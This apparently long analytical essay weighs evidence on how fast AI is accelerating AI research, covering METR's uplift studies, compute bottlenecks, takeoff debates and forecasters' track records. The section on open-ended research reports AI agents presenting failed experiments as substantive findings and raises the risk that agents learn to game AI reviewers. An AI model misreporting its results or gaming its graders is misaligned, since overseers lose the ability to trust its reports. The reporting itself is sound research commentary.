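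METR has distrusted self-reports since a trial it ran in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI than without it. The trial used models from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence of how much AI helps developers now. It is still relevant that the participants misjudged their own speed immediately after doing the work.

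In February, METR (2026) reported that newer models probably did speed developers up, but that its method had stopped producing reliable results. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and they held back from the trial tasks they didn't want to do unaided. If AI helped most on those tasks, the trial would have understated the speedup.

METR avoided this problem by comparing two models instead of comparing AI with no AI. In a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave participants eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, or the newer Claude Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8x speedup. This is much better evidence than an emoji poll, and the gain is large for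 less than a year of model development. But AI should do especially well on this task, since anyone can time a script and see at once whether a change has helped.

Tadepalli assessed how much AI speeds up research by considering what a company would give up to keep using it. In an earlier post, he had calculated that a sevenfold uplift could speed up progress by a factor of about 1.6. He now finds that uplift implausible, because it implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of the compute it uses for experiments, than give up frontier AI.

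These percentages come from a model of Greenblatt's, in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45.

An uplift of seven makes progress 2.9 times as fast, because 7^0.55 is about 2.9. To slow progress by the same factor, Anthropic would have to cut its experimental compute to about 9% of what it was. People in large teams get in each other's way, so the rule for researchers is that a team must be 49 times as large, rather than seven, to match one that works seven times as fast.

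That rule makes the implication less absurd than it sounds. Cotra had accepted something close to it two weeks earlier, when she wrote that Anthropic probably could not have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people. The claim is still strong, and Tadepalli suspects that most researchers at Anthropic would reject it if asked.

OpenAI did ask its researchers something similar. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. In the same model, both answers imply an uplift of about 1.3, which would raise the overall pace by only 10 to 12%. Tadepalli thinks the true uplift is higher, but not by much.

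This 1.3 isn't fully comparable with Anthropic's 12. The survey leaves out whatever help researchers were already getting from GPT-5.2, a capable model released in December 2025. That omission matters less when explaining METR's result, because METR also measured a change since late 2025. The two surveys also took place at different companies, and someone asked to give up two fifths of their colleagues may hesitate for reasons unrelated to output.

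Even so, asking people what they would sacrifice is probably better than asking how many times faster they feel. Tadepalli wrote his review of METR's assessment in eight hours and guesses that it would have taken a working week without AI, a fivefold speedup, but he would not claim the same for the rest of his work. He also doubts that people who call themselves 12 times as productive would be happy to say they were 1,100% more productive.

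### More chips for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli points out that it did not rule this out for experimental compute. He thinks faster growth there is very likely, because a sensible company would give researchers more chips if AI let them write and test many more ideas. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend raises the overall pace to 1.24 times, even with no change in uplift.

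This greatly changes how much uplift METR's result requires. The table uses Greenblatt's exponents and assumes that software previously accounted for two thirds of progress. Together these reproduce Tadepalli's 1.24. The last column assumes that Anthropic increased its experimental compute, relative to trend, by the same factor as the uplift.

| Pace to explain | Uplift needed if experimental compute stayed on trend | Uplift needed if experimental compute rose in step |
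|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 1.9 (METR's main estimate) | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| 2.8 (top of METR's interval) | 10.8 | 3.7 |

All these figures would be higher if adjusted for ideas getting harder to find. They still show why people who accept METR's measurements can disagree so much about what is happening inside Anthropic. An uplift of 1.6 is not far above the answer from OpenAI's survey, while 10.8 is close to what Anthropic's staff report.

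Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once experimental compute is counted. If labour and compute grew by the same factor, their exponents imply a 55 to 45 split, so METR's 80% would become 44% for AI and 36% for compute.

Tadepalli has no figures for Anthropic's experimental compute, though, and infers its growth from what a sensible company would do. Chips are expensive and scarce, so to get more for experiments, Anthropic would have had to buy them or divert them from training runs and paying customers. If that compute grew less than he expects, AI deserves more of the credit. METR's staff also saw internal evidence that he did not, and they still settled on 80%.

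Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought chips for experiments because AI had given its researchers more to test, then AI was indirectly responsible for that part of the acceleration too. That may be a fair description of the past year, but the argument for a very fast takeoff concerns a software loop that runs on a fixed number of chips. Once a company has moved all the chips it can into experiments, it has to wait for factories to make more.

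This also affects what Davidson concluded from METR's result. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) called it strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, and moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. In his view, it refutes the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, because the pace of progress doubled when labour was growing much faster than before but compute was not. If experimental compute was also growing faster, that refutation is much weaker. Davidson was writing ten days before Tadepalli's objection appeared, but he already thought that bottlenecks might appear later and that the question "still could go either way".

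Davidson also argued that faster progress would make an explosion more likely even if AI labour were not the reason, because research effort must then yield more progress than people had thought. But extra experimental compute could also explain faster progress, since it increases the research effort without more help from AI or better returns on that effort.

Greenblatt had expected much less than METR found. In the spring he thought a fourfold uplift at Anthropic was very unlikely, and Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3.

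### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

If AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, other companies with similar models should see some of the same speedup. But answers to OpenAI's survey imply a much smaller speedup, and Tadepalli finds that Google DeepMind's results on research automation also look closer to OpenAI's than to what METR described at Anthropic.

Tadepalli also argues that DeepMind's recent success suggests better internal AI is not decisive. In the spring, DeepMind's best public model was far behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and he no longer considered the company a contender. Its newest Gemini models now compete with the best. If better internal AI were decisive, a company with weaker internal AI should have fallen further behind. He concedes that DeepMind may still trail on unreleased models. A company that is behind can also catch up by pursuing ideas that its competitors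 have already shown to work, which takes less research than finding them. DeepMind's recovery is therefore only weak evidence against a very large AI speedup at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Tasks that are hard to check

All of METR's figures for Anthropic concern well-specified tasks, whose answers are easy to check. METR's best-known measure of AI progress, the growth in models' time horizons, has had the same limitation. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of expert work, at which it succeeds half the time.

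Estimates of time horizons have become less precise as the horizons have grown. In January Cotra predicted that the longest would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early March METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do nearly all of the tasks, so few were left that could distinguish it from a better model. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in the set it introduced in January, and relied on estimates for the rest (METR, 2026). The interval is too wide to show whether the pace of progress has doubled.

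In November METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results. On tasks that a computer can check, capabilities kept growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by *MIT Technology Review*. The models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

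These weaknesses matter for the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, because such a system would need good judgement about which experiments to run. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a computer can quickly score each attempt, and benchmarks show the fastest progress on those tasks. Anthropic's index could therefore rise at twice its old rate while AI's judgement about experiments improved much more slowly.

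However, AI can speed up researchers who have good judgement even if its own is weak. A researcher with mediocre assistants who can build and run anything overnight will still get through more ideas. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details. AI's weak judgement is stronger evidence against full automation next year than against the speedup METR measured.

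### Finding out which explanation is right

The measurements suggest that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has likely sped up since late 2025, and that AI likely contributed. They don't show whether recent models have made its researchers one and a half times as fast or ten times as fast.

The most useful missing data is Anthropic's quarterly compute use for experiments since early 2024. If it stayed on trend while the pace of progress nearly doubled, Tadepalli's main alternative fails and the uplift is probably close to five or higher. If it rose to two or three times its trend, an uplift of about two would be enough to explain the faster progress. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers report how they allocate their compute, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. A snapshot can't show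 whether growth has departed from its trend, so the figures would have to start before the acceleration began.

The cause of the jump in Anthropic's scores will also become clearer with time. If it was the move to larger models, growth should soon fall back towards the old rate. If it was mainly AI labour, growth should keep speeding up as Anthropic's researchers get better models, including in quarters when their supply of chips grows no faster than usual.

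A company could get a more direct answer by extending METR's pilot from one task to real research. It could give randomly chosen teams year-old models for a month and keep their compute budgets the same. Researchers who don't know which teams had the old models would then judge the results. The experiment would set those teams back by four fifths of a month's work if newer models have made researchers five times as fast, but by less than a quarter if the true figure is 1.3.

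## Whether automated AI research would quickly change everything else

Even if the software loop works and a company has a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) by the end of 2027, two separate steps would remain. The company would have to develop AI that beats top experts at virtually everything (TED-AI), and offices, hospitals and factories would have to adopt it. Someone could expect TED-AI in 2028 and still think the economy will take twenty years to absorb it.

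### From AI research to every other field

People who expect a fast takeoff usually think an SAR would soon lead to TED-AI. Mowshowitz reasons that a company with an SAR could use it to build better AI, and so would quickly have AI that can do everything else. Lifland and colleagues forecast only months between an SAR and TED-AI.

An AI that excels at research might already be good at other work, since law and management also take planning and judgement about evidence. Or it might be bad at law but able to build an AI that is good at it. The second route is more plausible because it doesn't require research skill to carry over to other work. Law students become good lawyers after reading a tiny fraction of the text used to train a language model, so a profession can be learned from much less data than AI now needs. If an SAR worked out how to make AI learn from that little data, it could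 train AI for most professions on material that already exists.

As Tadepalli points out, METR's evidence from Anthropic concerns the automation of AI research and has no bearing on this step. People who already thought progress would hit a ceiling before AI mastered every field therefore have no reason to change their minds.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects something like that ceiling. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he predicts that within a few years AI will be superhuman at the engineering that makes large numbers of chips work together. He also finds it reasonable to expect AI to take over much of the research on pretraining today's kind of model in two to three years. He thinks these advances will make experiments far easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". If he is right, something close to an SAR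 could arrive before 2030, but TED-AI might not follow for a long time.

### Vague goals and slow data

Many doubts about the step to TED-AI concern how AI learns. Reinforcement learning relies on quick scores, and nobody has a quick way to score a legal strategy, a school or a research question. People call tasks without quick scores "fuzzy tasks".

AI research also includes fuzzy tasks, and Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on two of them in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and credits for running experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers gave the agents' papers overall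 scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents proposed much the same ideas as the human authors. They then tested those ideas on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up, and presented the failures as substantive findings. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in nearly all the same ways.

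Two papers are a small sample, the reviewers knew that AI had done the work, and companies have released better models since August. The lack of a score also seems not to have been the whole problem, because the agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never got an acceptance. The AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the human reviewers raised later, and the agents responded by adding caveats. So AI could already detect that the work was poor, and a company might be able to train agents on its judgement. But the agents might learn to get better reviews from the AI without doing better research. Guarding against this takes human experts, who need days to grade a paper properly, and reinforcement learning can need thousands of graded attempts.

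The other common objection is that AI needs data from the world, which takes time to collect. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) replies in *AI is not a normal technology* that companies can pay people to record themselves doing whatever AI can't yet do, then train the next model on the recordings. Companies already buy training material on a large scale. Lambert writes that more sellers of reinforcement-learning tasks than he expected have passed $100 million or even $1 billion in revenue. He thinks much of what they sell is bad but fixable.

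AI can learn from recordings what experts do, but not what nobody knows yet, such as whether a new drug damages the liver after five years. This common objection to TED-AI is weaker than it seems, because TED-AI only has to beat the top experts, and they don't know these things either. It is a much stronger objection to AI going far beyond experts in fields where knowledge comes from long trials. For TED-AI, the scarce data are the cases that experts remember, such as the thousands of patients a doctor has treated and how they fared. Some of these data are in medical records, and the rest would take years to collect again.

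In the spring, AI was still far from TED-AI, which would have to be able to automate 95% of remote jobs. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cites findings that AI was failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. The failure rate doesn't show how long the remaining progress will take, and that is in dispute. METR had found evidence that AI can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding in a few years, but MIT FutureTech presents its new research as overturning the view that AI will overtake workers in such sudden surges.

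### Mathematics as a test

AI has advanced furthest in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof. Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. This autumn, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours.

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician affiliated with Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, after working with Claude for about six weeks. The proof first appeared as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI separately released proofs that the complexity classes VP and VNP differ, which settles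 an algebraic version of the P versus NP problem.

Even in mathematics, some of the work is hard to check. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone has to judge whether that statement correctly expresses the conjecture. Mathematicians had already vetted a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis, but Anthropic noted in its paper that only AI readers had judged the formal statement for VP and VNP. People still chose the problems and supplied the first strategies.

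In the same month, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, used GPT-6 Astra to develop a quantum theory of gravity, which he set out in 83 pages. Physicists are still arguing about it. Lean could in principle check the derivations, but not whether the theory describes nature. The theory may turn out to be as good as the proofs, but nobody could find that out within a day, and AI can't learn quickly from attempts that take years to judge.

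Ord, in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Patel answers that AI solved one of the great problems without being able to do either, and that AI research needs those abilities even less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand things, while AI companies mostly want recipes that train better models, even if nobody understands why they work. Patel also thinks that much of the progress in AI comes from combining existing ideas. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

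This is a good argument that AI will soon do AI research, but it makes the next step harder to defend. The more AI research resembles proving theorems, the less we can infer from success at it about law, medicine or management. TED-AI would then depend almost entirely on what an SAR could build. Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly next year, because he thinks automated research would squeeze a great deal of progress into a single year. We can infer little from the mathematics results about whether that progress would extend to fuzzy tasks. METR's November tests, in which AI designed evaluations that METR's staff found useless, suggest that AI had become skilled at checkable tasks without gaining the judgement that other tasks need.

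### AI as normal technology

If TED-AI did arrive, it would still have to change the economy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, have made the best-known argument that this will be slow. In April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compared AI with electricity and the internet and predicted that transformative economic effects would take decades. They described this as their median outcome and did not attach probabilities to it. The argument divides the spread of a technology into stages, each with its own speed limit:

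1. **Capability.** Researchers invent methods, such as large language models, that make AI better at various tasks. This can happen fast.
2. **Application.** Developers turn a capability into a product that people can use. A model can do well on tests long before anyone has built something useful with it.
3. **Adoption.** People and firms decide to use the product, and learn how.
4. **Institutional change.** Firms reorganise around the technology, and professions and laws adjust.

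Narayanan and Kapoor's essay describes three main stages, and Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, add adaptation as a fourth. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, gives an example from law. A company trains a new language model, another uses it to power a better legal research tool, and then someone has to persuade large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool. To get the largest gains, the firms would probably also have to change how they train junior lawyers and charge clients.

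The conclusion follows only if the later stages stay slow as AI improves. Better AI speeds up the first stage and can help developers build products, but it does less to speed up a hospital's decision to trust a product or a parliament's decision to allow one.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later clarified in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and warned readers against adopting the thesis because GPT-5 had disappointed them. By the same logic, an impressive model is no reason to drop the thesis, because it is mostly about what happens after a model exists.

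In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk last July, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example from recursive self-improvement. Even then, he said, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects future jobs to be radically different.

In November, Kapoor and Narayanan announced a new research organisation with their colleague Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They still think people and organisations will limit the pace of change more than AI's capabilities will.

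The 2025 essay rejected fast-takeoff scenarios outright, while the 2026 talk treats recursive self-improvement as something that could make the framework stop working. The framework therefore can't count as evidence against a takeoff. Kapoor and Narayanan have separate evidence for doubting one, mainly the two papers that agents failed to write.

### Going around slow adopters

The obvious reply is that TED-AI, unlike electricity, could run a company. If law firms are slow to adopt AI, an AI company can sell legal services itself. Its customers can switch to this cheaper supplier without reorganising anything. The slow firms then adopt AI or lose their business.

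Kapoor and colleagues call the extreme version of this view technological determinism, in which superintelligence overcomes every obstacle. They attribute it to many heads of AI companies and to some of the industry's strongest critics. They give examples of obstacles that a new company can't simply avoid. Some places ban AI from giving legal advice, people resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and new drugs must go through years of clinical trials, however quickly AI discovers them.

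So bypassing slow adopters should work best where customers buy finished work online and sellers don't need a licence, as with translation, software or bookkeeping, and worst in medicine. But Kapoor and colleagues think simulated testing and better regulation might shorten drug trials. A government that feared falling behind a rival might also loosen its rules quickly.

Computing power would also limit the new companies at first, because TED-AI could arrive long before there were enough chips to run it in every remote job.

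### Explosive growth and the tasks that stay hard

Economists usually call growth explosive if output rises by about 30% a year, which doubles it in under three years. World output grew by about 3% a year in the 2010s.

The argument for explosive growth starts from standard growth theory, in which output depends on workers, capital and ideas. Investment can increase capital quickly, but not the number of workers by much, so each extra machine eventually adds less than the last. If AI can do any worker's job, investment can add workers too, and that limit goes away. If the AI workers also come up with new ideas, a larger economy has more workers and more ideas, and growth can keep accelerating.

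The main argument against it is that the tasks AI can't do would limit how much output could grow. Suppose the economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, AI does a share p of the work for free, and everyone who used to do that work moves to the remaining tasks. Output then rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − p). This is Amdahl's law again, with an infinite speedup for the automated part.

| Share of work automated | Total rise in output | Annual growth if it takes 5 years | Annual growth if it takes 30 years |
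|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 15% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 10 times | 58% | 8% |
| 99% | 100 times | 151% | 17% |

The tasks that stay hard to automate limit the total gain. They don't by themselves make growth slow before it reaches that limit, so a sceptic also has to argue that automation will take a long time or stop early. It might well stop early, because TED-AI covers only cognitive tasks. If those made up half of all work, output would double and then stall until robots could do the rest.

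The calculation overstates the effect of automation by assuming that people change jobs at once and that AI workers cost nothing. But its assumption of fixed proportions makes the estimate too low, because people tend to buy more of whatever becomes cheap.

The history of farming gives sceptics some support. Farming employed about two fifths of American workers in 1900 and employs under 2% now. As food became cheaper, people spent their money on other things, so farming became a smaller part of the economy and overall growth stayed ordinary. Economists call a related pattern Baumol's cost disease: prices fall where productivity rises fastest, and more and more spending goes to whatever is slow to improve, such as care for the elderly. However, farm workers had several generations to move into jobs that only people could do. The comparison would fail if AI learned those jobs too within a few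 years.

### Adoption, profits and revenue in late 2026

So far the effects on the economy are modest. According to Census Bureau figures in *Fortune*'s *Goldman crunches the layoff math* from December, about a quarter of American businesses use AI, though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, no more than before.

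The clearest job losses are in work that chatbots do well. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that call center employment worldwide had fallen 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline ended a decade of growth, but it is small for an occupation that seemed among the easiest to automate.

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to *Fortune*'s article *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. At an annual rate, that is $68 billion, or about 0.06% of world output. Even if all of it were new output, economists would struggle to find it in the growth statistics.

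Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff use revenue as evidence. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use it as one way to estimate when AI will automate coding, though they prefer to use the uplift that AI gives programmers. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful. But if Anthropic's revenue kept growing twelvefold a year, it would exceed the world's present output within three years. Either the growth slows, as it had already begun to last quarter, or the economy changes radically, and the revenue figures can't show which will happen.

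Both views predict modest economic effects at this date. On the normal trajectory, most firms are still working out what to do with AI. If a fast takeoff is coming, the AI that would transform the economy doesn't exist yet, and AI companies might keep their best systems and many of their chips for research. OpenAI ranks AI that can do AI research above models that sell, according to an interview quoted in the introduction to Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. Someone who starts at even odds, and gives today's economic figures an 80% chance on the normal trajectory and a 70% chance before a fast takeoff, should move only to 53% for the normal trajectory.

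### Where the two views disagree soonest

The first disagreements are about what AI can do beyond checkable tasks, and the last are about growth statistics. The dates below are rough and assume that, if takeoff is fast, an SAR arrives in 2027 or 2028.

| What to watch | If takeoff is fast | If the trajectory is normal | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended research, graded by experts who have worked on the same question | Experts begin to accept AI's work | AI does the engineering but still fails at the research | 2027 |
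| Remote freelance projects | AI goes from failing at most of them to completing most of them, across many fields at once | AI improves one field at a time, as companies collect data for each | 2027–2028 |
| Unlicensed services sold online | Firms staffed almost entirely by AI take much of the market | Existing firms adopt AI gradually and keep most of their customers | 2028–2029 |
| National output | Growth in a leading economy rises well above 5% a year | Growth stays near its recent range | 2030 or later |

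Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their research tests regularly with newer models, so the first result may come within months. If experts started accepting the agents' papers, that would weaken Kapoor and colleagues' case against recursive self-improvement but not their argument about adoption. Unlicensed services are a more direct test of that argument, because regulation couldn't explain slow adoption there. If translators and bookkeepers still had most of their customers two years after TED-AI arrived, even with enough chips to run it, it would be hard to keep believing that AI workers can bypass slow adopters.

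## Who has been wrong, in which direction, and by how much

People have been predicting when AI milestones will arrive since the 1950s, so both enthusiasts and doubters have a record. Enthusiasts made the famous errors, expecting human-level machines decades too soon. Since 2022, most of the checkable errors have been underestimates of AI progress.

### Machines that did not come

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". Machines still can't do much of the physical work that people do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him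 as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

These are false alarms, meaning predictions of rapid change that did not come. All four appear on the website The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026). Some of its verdicts are too harsh. It lists Vinge as wrong from 2023 because he wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. But in the same paper he allowed until 2030.

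The site also lists Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The site counts him as wrong because the number of American radiologists has grown, but that doesn't show whether AI reads scans better than they do. His advice to stop training radiologists was a worse mistake, since the profession is now short of staff.

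The best-known study of old AI predictions, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), examined 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and experts' dates looked much like everyone else's. One possible explanation is that people picked dates close enough to be exciting but too far off to embarrass them. The study is a good reason to distrust an expert's unsupported date. It is less relevant to forecasts that extend a measured trend, which were rare in 2012.

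Company leaders now make many of the boldest claims, often with deadlines only months away. By September, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions and marked four as missed: Hinton's, and one each by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce in 2025, and it is hard to see why this was marked as missed, since he claimed only that it was possible.

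Company leaders' errors have been small compared with Simon's. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reviewed the past 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that company leaders were the main group to expect too much, and only by a little. Someone who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to eighteen would have done pretty well. If this rule of thumb for near-term claims also held for longer ones, "in two years" would mean two to six years.

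### Panels that expected too little

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were a mix of experts in relevant fields and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record on earlier forecasting questions, mostly about geopolitics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that participants were rewarded for both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers.

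The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated AI's performance on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

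Superforecasters did no worse than experts on the tournament as a whole, so they don't lack skill. But individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. A habit of expecting little change works well on such questions, but superforecasters probably also applied it to AI, where it doesn't work.

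The same institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, AI industry workers and policy specialists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the panel's first 339 experts. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. The median member of the public expected 50%. AI scored 94% in September 2026.

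Part of that jump may come from a change in the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that an update in June addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If the old answer key marked some correct answers wrong, scores would have risen after the correction even if no model had improved. The correction can't explain everything, because other mathematics forecasts were wrong by just as much.

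The LEAP panel did no better on programming. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The previous best models had solved one each, and three between them. Five is still a clear advance, but a smaller one than the percentages suggest.

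By spring 2026 the panel had seen several such misses, and its forecasts were still too low. The median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person up to 3.4 hours. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened and had reached 3.1 hours by the time it closed three weeks later, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

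The largest error in years comes from a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the latest in a series described in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Todd reports that their median date for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI solved one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, less than two years into an expected wait of about 30. Simon and Newell erred in the other direction when they predicted a computer chess champion within ten years, since it took 39. In proportion, the researchers' error was about four times as large as theirs.

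Their forecast was a median, so they thought an earlier date was quite possible. The LEAP experts did better on a similar question, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%. Todd generally expected faster progress than they did, but he gave only a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027.

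### The main figures

| Question | Who forecast, and when | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | Superforecasters and experts, 2022 | 2.3% and 8.6% chance | July 2025 | Too slow |
| Major open mathematics problem | AI researchers, December 2024 | Median about 2054 | September 2026 | Too slow |
| FrontierMath | LEAP experts, 2025 | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
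| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | LEAP experts, late 2025 | 33% by end of 2030 | 33% within weeks | Too slow |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | Readers of AI Digest, around the start of 2025 | 62% by end of 2025 | 82% | Too slow |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | Same readers | 88% by end of 2025 | 80.9% | Too fast |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Same readers | $16 billion by end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
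| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $105 billion by August 2026 | Too slow |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% | Too slow |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | Readers of AI Digest | 2% by end of 2025 | About 0.6% | Too fast |
| Share of doctors' work that technology replaces | Vinod Khosla, investor, 2012 | 80% within ten years | Nothing close; more doctors at work | Too fast |

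AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people, most of them early in their careers. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. As a group, they were far more bullish than the LEAP experts. Epoch AI reviewed their forecasts a year later. They did well on benchmarks. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, an AI research test, they forecast 1.1 and AI scored 1.13.

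They also had some luck with their timing. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* shows that people who answered before the announcement gave a median forecast for the end of 2025 that o3 beat within weeks. Comparing forecasters therefore requires knowing the month, and sometimes the day, when each one answered.

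### Two mistakes in extending a trend

Todd says his early forecasts were too low because AI capabilities had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend would last. His forecasts often fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one.

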